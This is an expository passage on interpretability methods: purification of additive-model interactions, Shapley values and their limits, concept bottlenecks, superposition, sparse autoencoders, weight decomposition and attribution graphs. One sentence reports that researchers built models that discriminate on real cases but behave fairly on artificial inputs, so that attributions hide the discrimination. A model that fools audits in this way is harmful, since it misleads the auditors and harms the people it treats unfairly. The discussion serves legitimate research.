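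1. For each value of the first feature, compute the average of the pair term, subtract it from the pair term and add it to the first feature's curve.
2. Do the same for each value of the second feature.
3. Repeat until all these averages are zero, then centre the curves by moving their averages into the intercept.

For the medicine rule with a 50% share for each medicine, one pass is enough:

| Pair term | Neither | Only medicine 2 | Only medicine 1 | Both |
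|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After step 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The same procedure applied to the rule "at least one medicine" gives the same four numbers with the signs reversed. "And" and "or" therefore differ only in their averages and in the sign of their joint effects. When some combinations are more common than others, the algorithm may need several passes, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly. In their simulations, the first pass moved nearly everything that had to move.

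In a model of Californian house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude originally showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, because high prices in Los Angeles and San Francisco raised the map along whole lines of latitude and longitude. Purification removed this error. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve but clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appears in many pairs. The GA2M had fitted its curves before its pairs, so fitting them in that order reduces the problem without solving it. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. The predictions hadn't changed, so the noise must already have been in the pair terms, where it was harder to see.

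Purification takes averages, which have to be weighted by some distribution of cases. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, weights from the training data and a blend of the two. In a model that mimicked a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, the strength of the single effects varied considerably with this choice. They argue for using the true distribution of cases, but it is seldom known. Like centring, purification makes the answer unique by adopting a convention that the data don't determine. The convention is sensible because it uses simple terms in preference to complicated ones.

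### Shapley values

Most models let any number of features interact, so an exact decomposition of a model with 10 features can have 1,024 terms, and each extra feature doubles that number. An attribution method instead gives each feature a single number, whatever the model. The most popular choice is Shapley values, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls the de facto standard. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. SHAP, a widely used software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the idea to features.

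The method needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the group S have the patient's values and the rest have reference values. It then replaces the reference values with the patient's values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. As a formula, the share of feature i is

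φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the smoking example, the split of the 27-point rise in risk between age and smoking depended on which was counted first. Averaging the two splits gives the Shapley values, about 10 points for age and 17 for smoking.

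Shapley's argument for this average was that no other rule satisfies four conditions:

- *Efficiency:* the shares add up to the difference between the output and the reference output.
- *Symmetry:* two features that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- *Dummy:* a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- *Linearity:* if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

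Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out how much depends on the last of these conditions, linearity. Without it, one could give every feature that matters an equal share of the credit. In the smoking model, age and smoking contribute 0.5 and 0.8 in log odds relative to a non-smoker of 50, and an equal split would credit each with 0.65. Linearity makes Shapley values agree with the weights of a linear model. The condition is natural for additive models, but it's less clear why anyone should accept it for a model whose features interact.

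### Choosing the reference

The four conditions don't say what the reference should be. For a patient on both medicines, these are the shares:

| Reference | Medicine 1 | Medicine 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on neither medicine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Patient on medicine 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Population with 50% on each | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Population with 90% on each | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.19 |

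In the first row, whichever medicine comes second triggers the warning, and each comes second in half of the orders. In the second row, the reference patient already takes medicine 1, so only adding medicine 2 changes anything. A doctor could use the first row for a patient who started both medicines on the same day, and the second for someone who had taken medicine 1 for years.

When features in a population are correlated, one must also choose how to draw the missing ones. The most common choice, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), is the interventional value function, which draws them from the population regardless of the known features. The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known features.

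Kumar and colleagues argue that both choices cause problems. Suppose a model has three features and the third is always the product of the other two. The interventional method changes the third while keeping the others fixed, so it evaluates the model on cases that can't exist and that the model has learned nothing about. Other researchers have exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave fairly on the artificial ones, so that the attributions don't reveal the discrimination.

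The conditional method avoids impossible cases, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores if that feature helps to predict one the model uses. The shares also depend on which columns someone includes. Suppose half the patients take each medicine, independently of the other, and the records list medicine 2 twice, under its brand name and its generic name. With one column for each medicine, each gets a conditional share of 0.375. With the duplicate included, medicine 1 gets 0.417 and the two columns for medicine 2 get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together, although the patient and the warning are the same. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different figures.

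### Shapley values and additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show exactly what the averaging does. Every value function that meets a mild condition determines one decomposition of the model into single and joint effects. The Shapley value of a feature is then its single effect, plus half of each two-feature effect it takes part in, a third of each three-feature effect, and so on:

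φ₁ = f₁ + ½ (f₁₂ + f₁₃ + …) + ⅓ (f₁₂₃ + …) + …

With half the patients on each medicine, this gives 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.375, as in the table.

If a model is additive, its joint effects are zero and only f₁ remains. Interventional Shapley values therefore recover the centred curves of an additive model exactly, even when the features are correlated. Conditional Shapley values do so only when the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg checked the interventional result with the standard software on a trained additive model, and the values for individual cases lay almost exactly on the model's curve. They also define n-Shapley values, which measure effects for groups of up to n features, and prove that these recover any additive model whose terms involve at most n features each.

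Single-feature shares leave out information that the formula contains. For example, the models x₁ × x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ both output 1 for a patient on both medicines, and each medicine gets a share of 0.5 when the reference patient is on neither. If the patient stops taking medicine 1, the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's falls only to 0.5. The shares are the same for both models, so they can't be used to tell which one the hospital is using.

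Conversely, every decomposition comes from some value function. Someone could write x₁ × x₂ as x₁ + (x₁x₂ − x₁), treat the first part as the effect of medicine 1 and the bracket as the joint effect, and assign no single effect to medicine 2. For a patient on both medicines, the bracket is zero and medicine 1 gets all the credit. Using a patient on medicine 2 only as the reference gives the same result, which satisfies Shapley's conditions as well as any other. The conditions determine how to divide credit for a given value function, but they give no reason to prefer one value function to another.

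Equal division is only one way to treat joint effects. Fumagalli and colleagues compare it with leaving joint effects out and with giving each feature the full amount. With half the patients on each medicine, medicine 1's share is 0.25 if joint effects are left out, 0.375 if they are divided equally and 0.5 if each medicine gets the full amount. The choice of rule can also change the sign of a feature's share. They applied the three rules to a language model that rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" counted against the film when its joint effects were left out. It counted in favour when it got a share of them, because "but" raised the rating strongly in combination with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

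Reporting the joint effects separately would avoid such surprises, but it requires a lot of data. In simulations, Bordt and von Luxburg could precisely measure the joint effects of three features. They could also detect a joint effect of seven features, but measuring it would have required an impractical number of samples. Small samples produced false effects for smaller groups of features.

### What the numbers do not say about changing a feature

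A positive share does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model has one feature, x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's output is 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the Shapley value of x at that point is +2. But 2 is the highest output the model can give, so raising x from there can only lower the output.

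Their other example is a product of independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values. If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. Equal shares are defensible, since resetting either feature to its average makes the whole product zero. But they are useless to someone deciding which feature to change, because adding 1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.1 and adding 1 to x₂ raises it by 10.

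*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns such examples into a general result that covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the output minus the average reference output. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the share it would get if its own curve were the whole model. Shapley values from SHAP meet both conditions, as does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

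The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary in a neighbourhood of the case, and the reference data include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of models is flexible enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't.

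The proof builds two models that behave differently near the case and get the same share. Suppose the case is a 60-year-old, the reference is an 80-year-old, and two models predict days in hospital from age alone, with straight lines between these points:

| Age | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 60 | 5 | 5 |
| 65 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 80 (reference) | 3 | 3 |

Completeness requires age's share to be 5 − 3 = 2 in both models, but between 55 and 65 the prediction rises with age in model A and falls in model B. The share can also change while the local behaviour stays the same. If model A predicted 9 days at age 80, the share would be 5 − 9 = −4. Adding features doesn't help, because the predictions need not depend on them, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

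Suppose someone uses a feature's share to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as that feature increases near the case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the method's chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, plus its chance of being right on the falling model where it does worst, can't exceed 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature has any local effect. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results, but the theorem shows that such values don't justify that inference.

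The construction uses a model with a single feature, so interactions do not cause the failure. One number read off a curve in an additive model has the same defect, but with an additive model the reader can also see the whole curve, including which way it slopes at 60.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained models than for models constructed to make them fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore retrained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They computed attributions for 20 test cases per network and compared them with how the network's output changed when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's slope or behaviour near the test case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well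 on images.

The theorem doesn't rule out other approaches. The slope gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can alter the feature, run the model again, and measure the effect directly. For ten features, the paper estimates that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the effects above a given size with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. That number of runs is practical for many models.

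### Replies and repairs

One defence of Shapley values is that Bilodeau and colleagues test them on a question they were never meant to answer. The values compare a case with a reference that may be far away, so there is no reason to expect them to describe small changes. Bordt and von Luxburg make the underlying point that the values depend on the features of the case but not on how the model behaves around it. I find this defence of the mathematics convincing, but it doesn't help people who use the values to decide what to change, which is one of the main uses Bilodeau and colleagues had in mind.

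Some critics blame the value function and want to keep Shapley's formula. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two 0/1 features. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

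Relative to the average output of 0.75, the single effects are 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, and the joint effect is −0.5. The value for x₁ is zero because its half of the joint effect, −0.25, exactly cancels its single effect. The calculation is correct, but a value of zero does not mean that the feature didn't matter.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé use a different value function, which is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. A feature that is in no minimal set guaranteeing the prediction always gets 0. On standard datasets, the new rankings of features had essentially no correlation with SHAP's. This confirms that the choice of value function matters a great deal, though it can't show which ranking is better. The new scores divide up the credit for guaranteeing a prediction.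 They no longer add up to the prediction in days or log odds, so they aren't contributions in the sense used for linear and additive models.

Another solution is to report the interactions themselves. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a shift towards such explanations. It gives the example of models that match images to text, where single-feature values are not enough because what matters is which patch of the image goes with which word. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) extends its method to n-Shapley values, which become an exact decomposition when n equals the number of features.

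*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) still gives each feature one number, but divides each joint effect according to how it builds up over many small steps. When the inputs to x₁² × x₂ go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), ordinary Shapley values split the credit equally. With smaller and smaller steps, x₁'s share under Aumann-SHAP approaches two thirds, because x₁ is squared. The 
plain product x₁ × x₂ would still be split equally.

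None of these repairs addresses the instability that concurvity causes. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can always match the model, stay the same after retraining and rank every pair. If retraining can produce two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no fixed ranking of that pair can match both. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the values over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking far more stable, but features that deserve equal credit then tie. The average also describes a collection of models rather than the one in use.

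### Whether an attribution reveals a decomposition or imposes one

For an additive model, interventional Shapley values recover the curve that the model already contains for each feature, changing only where the curve's zero lies. This is an achievement because the method can do it without access to the model's formula.

When a model's features interact, an attribution imposes a decomposition on the model. The medicine rule outputs 1 only when both medicines are present. How much of that output an attribution credits to each medicine alone depends on the reference, and how it divides the rest depends on a rule that someone chose. Anyone who makes the same choices and computes exactly will get the same numbers. But two analysts who choose differently can both describe the model correctly and still disagree about which medicine deserves the credit, and studying the model further wouldn't settle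 the disagreement.

How much this matters depends on how much the features interact. On the income data that Bordt and von Luxburg used, a random forest relied on joint effects of many features, so its Shapley values consist partly of shares in effects that no single feature has. A model whose features interact strongly can still be easy to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg also found a great deal of interaction in nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions a person can explain by listing the most similar past cases, although such an explanation doesn't give the contributions of individual features.

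## Inputs and internal units that have no plain meaning

Weights, curves and Shapley values all attach a number to a feature, and the number helps only someone who knows what the feature stands for. A nurse can use the fact that a patient's age adds 0.4 days to a predicted stay, but not the fact that "column 17" does. This is why Lipton's condition that inputs be individually interpretable rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features.

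The card-fraud features were anonymous because their publishers withheld what went into them. Anyone can look up the definition of an engineered feature, such as the slope of the straight line that best fits a patient's blood pH over the first 12 hours, but few readers have a sense of what a high value means for the patient.

### What engineered features cost and gain

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that linear models often need such features to match neural networks, and cites one study as evidence, *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* by Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016). The data describe 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. Each record has hourly values for 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, though many values are missing. The task is to predict which of 128 diagnoses the child received.

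The researchers gave the hourly values directly to a recurrent neural network, which reads the hours in order and carries a memory forward. Logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every patient, so they gave it either raw values from three 12-hour stretches or a set of engineered features, including the highest and lowest readings, the trend, and how often staff took each measurement.

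| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 936 raw values and gap markers | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 engineered features | 0.847 |
| Ordinary neural network | The same engineered features | 0.867 |
| Recurrent network | Hourly values and gap markers | 0.873 |

The AUC pools the predictions for all the diagnoses, and a model that uses only how common each diagnosis is scores 0.713. Engineered features closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression and the recurrent network, but they left the linear model without readable inputs. Replacing the linear model with an ordinary neural network on the same features closed three quarters of the remaining gap.

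The engineered features harm decomposability more through their number and overlap than through unclear meaning, since most are easy to describe one at a time. For each measurement, the list includes the first reading, the last reading and the difference between them. A weight of 1 on the difference has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the last reading and −1 on the first, so the records can't determine how to divide the credit among the three.

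A gap marker is 1 if nobody took the measurement in that hour. In a linear model that records missing values as 0, the marker can only stand in for a fixed reading. If heart rate has a weight of 0.02 per beat and its marker has a weight of 1.6, a missing value counts as 80 beats per minute for every patient. A recurrent network can treat the same gap as harmless for a patient who went for a walk and as a warning sign for another. This improves its accuracy but means the marker makes no separate contribution.

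With the markers alone and no measurements, the recurrent network reached an AUC of 0.841, higher than logistic regression with the raw measurements. The feature "glucose not measured" is easy to understand, but it records a decision by the staff. Lipton and colleagues warn that using a model may change such decisions and so invalidate its predictions, much as would have happened with the asthma pattern.

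### Raw inputs that mean little alone

Lipton's argument assumes that raw inputs are intuitively meaningful. This is true of an hourly heart rate but doubtful for a pixel. We can describe a pixel precisely as "the brightness at row 14, column 9", but what a bright value there suggests depends on the pixels around it. Sliding the picture one pixel to the left hardly changes how it looks, but it can change nearly every input. It is unclear whether Lipton's "intuitive explanation" requires a reader to know only what an input records or also what its value suggests about the outcome.

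DNA allows a fairer test, because the letter at one position is much like a pixel. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) trained interpretable models on several DNA sequence tasks. One task was to distinguish places where a gene-silencing mark returns quickly after a drug is washed out from places where it returns slowly. Models given only the letters at fixed positions reached an AUC of 0.64, while models given richer features reached 0.87.

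In another task, the models predicted where RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, pauses along a gene. Every kind of ten-feature model scored between 0.92 and 0.96, including those limited to single positions. The researchers had centred each sequence on the possible pause, so a given position always had the same relation to the enzyme. A raw input can be informative alone when its position has a fixed role, unlike a pixel's position in an ordinary photograph.

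### Supplying inputs with names

In *SeqMaestro*, a language model wrote some of the richer features as small readable computations, such as counting each C followed directly by a G. An interpretable model then selected among them. In some versions, the language model also received the results of one round before proposing features for the next. Huynh and colleagues used this approach for decision trees, and *SeqMaestro* extends it to linear and additive models.

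On the gene-silencing task, every configuration that could represent the density of C-G pairs selected it, and this feature alone had an AUC of 0.84. Biologists already knew of the connection, so the language model might have recalled it. Saveliev and colleagues address this worry well by showing that a linear model restricted to positions and short letter patterns, with no language model involved, found the same connection. They also repeated the search without telling the language model which biological process was involved, but this check is weaker because a language model might suggest C-G density for almost any question about DNA.

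The pausing models linked pausing to the letter G at and just before the pause. An earlier laboratory experiment supports this. Inserting a stretch of DNA that produced RNA without any G abolished pausing near the start of one gene, and turning the stretch around, which put G back into the RNA, restored pausing. Readable features make such a hypothesis easier to state, but it still has to be tested by experiment.

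For images, the best-known approach is a concept bottleneck model. A neural network first scores a list of concepts that people have named, and a simple model then predicts the outcome from those scores alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the second step might be

severity = 1 + 4 × spurs + 3 × narrowing

where each score lies between 0 and 1. The inputs to this formula have plain meanings, their contributions are separate, and a doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it.

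The weakness of this design is leakage, where a concept's score also carries information about something else. Suppose severity also depends on the thickness of the cartilage, which isn't on the list of concepts. If both steps train together, the network can reduce its error by giving spurs a score of 0.95 when the cartilage is thin and 0.75 when it is thick. Both scores count as "spurs present", so an accuracy check on the concept finds no error. But the contributions are 3.8 and 3.0, and the difference of 0.8 comes from the cartilage's thickness. A doctor who confirms the spurs by changing 0.75 to 1 then raises the predicted severity by a whole point for no medical reason.

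Rounding every score to 0 or 1 stops information from leaking this way, though it usually lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. If the two steps are trained separately, training no longer directly rewards leakage. Even then, a score that reflects the network's confidence may vary with things other than the concept. Labels on internal units therefore need testing, as do labels on the units that researchers find inside ordinary neural networks.

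### Neurons and superposition

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Researchers once hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025), this failed because of polysemanticity, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

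The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction instead of a unit of its own. Two units are enough to store three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

We read how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each unit's value by the concept's number for that unit and adding the results. If only A is present, the units hold (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Setting negative readings to zero then gives exactly the right values. If A and B are both present, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are both 0.5, half what they should be. Superposition therefore works well when concepts seldom occur together. In this example, unit 1 responds to all three concepts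 and so has no single meaning, although the network represents each concept clearly.

### A transformer's output is nearly a sum

Most language models are transformers, whose structure looks promising for decomposition. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. This list starts as the token's embedding, which represents the token. Attention layers and feedforward layers then add their outputs to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while feedforward layers process each token separately. At the end, the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the numbers in the list by the matching numbers in that token's own direction and adding up the products.

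If that were all, each component's contribution to a word's score would be exact, as in a linear model. But just before the scoring, the model normalises the list. In one common method it divides every number by the list's root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value. Suppose the list has two numbers, and a word's score is simply the first of them after normalisation:

| Component | Adds to the list | Contribution to the score |
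|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0.25 |
| Attention | (3, 0) | 0.75 |
| Feedforward | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Total | (4, 4) | 1 |

The root mean square of (4, 4) is 4, so each contribution is a quarter of what the component adds to the first number. The feedforward layer appears to contribute nothing, but without it the list would be (4, 1), the divisor would fall to about 2.92, and the score would rise from 1 to 1.37. Normalisation makes the components interact, because each affects the divisor for all the others. Researchers usually hold the divisor at its actual value, which makes the contributions add up exactly but hides this effect.

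The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so these contributions, like those in logistic regression, add up on a logarithmic scale. They cover only direct effects. An early layer may contribute nothing directly to a word's score and still be essential because later layers use its output. A whole layer's contribution also has no plain meaning, since the layer does many things at once.

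### Sparse autoencoders, step by step

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one has to do so with few active units. Leask and colleagues call these units latents, a name that avoids confusion with a model's input features. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the list of numbers x at one place in it.
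2. Compute a longer list, f = σ(Wx + b), with one entry per latent. W and b are learned, and σ sets negative values to zero. In the popular TopK version, it keeps only the k largest entries, for example 64 out of 16,384.
3. Rebuild x by multiplying each latent's value by that latent's own direction and adding the results, plus a constant.
4. Adjust all the learned numbers to reduce the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, together with a penalty on using many latents if σ doesn't already limit them.
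5. Collect the passages that activate each latent most, and have a person or a language model write a label for it.

In the example with three concepts in two units, an autoencoder with one latent for each direction would recover all three. Its reconstruction is a sum of contributions, one from each active latent, so the autoencoder is an additive model of the network's internal state.

An autoencoder's reconstruction only approximates a model's internal activity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from GPT-4. When researchers replaced the activity at a single layer with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model performed about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The reconstruction therefore left out a large part of what the model had learned, whatever the latents mean.

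### Whether different runs find the same latents

If latents are the model's real parts, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. They paired the latents of the two autoencoders to be as similar as possible and counted a pair as shared if both their input weights and their output directions were closely aligned.

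In Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, the autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of 131,000. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had convincing labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Overlap was greater with smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older design that used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, so the amount of disagreement depends on choices unrelated to the language model.

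Leask and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's latents are complete and whether they can be split into simpler parts. When they moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller autoencoders had missed some information entirely. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder's latents, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

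Sparsity encourages autoencoders to learn latents that combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger autoencoder can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The penalty on active latents favours the nine, even if the network treats colour and shape independently. In the terms used for additive models, the autoencoder has created an interaction term where two single effects would be enough.

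Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the best case for the other side. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, perhaps because the autoencoders here were smaller. Most latents reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

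Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Labels for unstable latents mentioned substrings, or fragments of words, in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found a similar pattern in image models. In three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of 640 sampled latents carried over to all four other seeds, but on most of the autoencoders these latents accounted for more of the layer's activity than random sets of the same size.

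Even the unstable latents were not noise, because although each changed from run to run, together they covered nearly the same region of the network's internal space. Similarly, two people can describe the same place on a map using different directions, one in steps north and east, the other in steps north-east and south-east. In the concurvity example, the data likewise determined the thermometers' joint contribution but not how to divide it.

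Agreement between runs is still weaker evidence than it looks, because all 96 autoencoders had the same design and the same limit on active latents. "Blue square" could recur across runs because the method favors it. Good labels aren't conclusive either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders produced latents with plausible explanations even when trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

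### Splitting the weights

Latents describe what a network represents at a given point, but not how its weights compute the next step. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split up the weights themselves. Each layer stores its weights in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which computes one number from the input and outputs a fixed direction scaled by that number.

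The weights alone don't determine how a model divides into pieces. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged could consist of one piece that copies the first number and another that copies the second, which splits (5, 1) into (5, 0) + (0, 1). It could equally consist of one piece that writes the average to both places and another that writes half the difference with opposite signs, which splits (5, 1) into (3, 3) + (2, −2). Both descriptions are exact for every input.

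Bushnaq and colleagues choose between such descriptions by counting the pieces each input needs. If the inputs usually have only one nonzero number, like (5, 0), the first description needs one piece and the second needs both. Their method, VPD, trains the pieces to add up to the original weights while using as few as possible on each input. It also requires that the output stay the same when the unneeded pieces are switched off in any combination, including combinations an optimiser picks to do the most damage. Without this condition, training could produce a separate piece for every training example, and the result would amount to a lookup table.

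On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average token needed 205. Making up to four times as many pieces available barely changed the number in use, whereas comparable methods based on activity kept splitting their latents as their capacity grew. Some pieces also crossed the boundaries of the architecture. For example, a single pair accounted for attention to recent tokens in several of the parallel heads that make up an attention layer.

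The decomposition is far from complete. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model performed as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Some combinations of the unneeded pieces also could not be removed safely. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence), and after 320 steps they differed by 40.

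The pieces from different seeds also matched poorly. On a scale where identical directions score 1, the average best match was 0.28 for whole pieces, compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many sets of pieces may be equally faithful, with no single correct one. If so, different seeds can produce the same number of pieces without producing the same pieces, just as describing a flat map takes two directions, but any two that aren't parallel will work.

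### Attribution graphs and what they leave out

An attribution graph traces one prediction through a network. Its nodes are latents or pieces of weights, and its arrows show how strongly each node is estimated to influence the next. Anthropic researchers made these graphs well known in 2025, using transcoders, which are sparse networks that approximate a layer's computation rather than only reconstructing its activity. Whatever the transcoders don't capture appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no meaning that can be read.

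The size of that error depends on how the transcoders are used. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the feedforward layers of their small model with transcoders. One set raised the model's prediction loss by 0.18 when each transcoder received the original model's activity, but similar sets raised it by about 3 when the transcoders received each other's output. Transcoders trained on each other's output failed when they received the original model's activity instead, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. VPD's pieces raised the loss by 0.3 to 0.4 in every arrangement, so they were less accurate than the best transcoders but far more consistent.

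The researchers also drew their own graphs. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing ">". A graph of 14 pieces was enough to reproduce this prediction. It showed information about the opening bracket passing through an attention layer to feedforward layers that select the matching symbol. But the 14 pieces failed completely when the researchers allowed harmful combinations of the other pieces, and a more robust graph was much larger.

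Removing one of two important feedforward pieces from the full model lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In log odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19, close to the joint drop of 3.22. The two pieces therefore made almost perfectly separate contributions on this prompt, although the graph shows one feeding into the other. This is a single example, and the pattern does not appear in probabilities, where the separate drops add up to more than the original 0.547.

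An attribution graph does not contain enough information to calculate the model's output, because its arrows give the strength of each influence but not the function that connects one node to the next. The graph also has the weaknesses of attribution methods. For instance, when attention is almost entirely on one token, gradient-based methods underestimate the effect of removing that token's information.

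### Evidence from editing

A stronger test of a part is to change it and see whether the predicted effect follows. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model would produce the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, with limited effects on other text. But they had picked a favourable case, and standard fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The fine-tuning also relied partly on the decomposition, because the researchers had used the same part to select the examples.

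*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested edits on larger models. Its method, ASPD, ties each piece of a weight matrix to one latent in the network's activity. For a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces most relevant to a chosen latent was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces, while VPD's pieces did no better than random ones.

They also tested whether a language model could pick out the one passage in five that doesn't activate a given piece. On Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. These results count against VPD at this scale, but they come from a rival method's developers and cover only one matrix in each model, whereas VPD was designed to decompose a whole network together. If latents vary with the seed, pieces tied to them may vary too.

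Another option is to train a network that is easier to decompose. Weight-sparse transformers keep most of their weights at zero throughout training, so each unit connects to only a few others, and the path that produces a simple behaviour can be short enough to trace by hand. Cao and colleagues group them with models whose weights are interpretable by design. Replacing an existing model in this way avoids having to decide which decomposition of it is right.

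Successful edits show that a part has a real effect, but not that it belongs to the only correct set of parts. In the matrix that copies two numbers, one person could delete the piece that writes the average and correctly predict the result, and another could do the same with the piece that copies the first number.

### A standard for comparing decompositions

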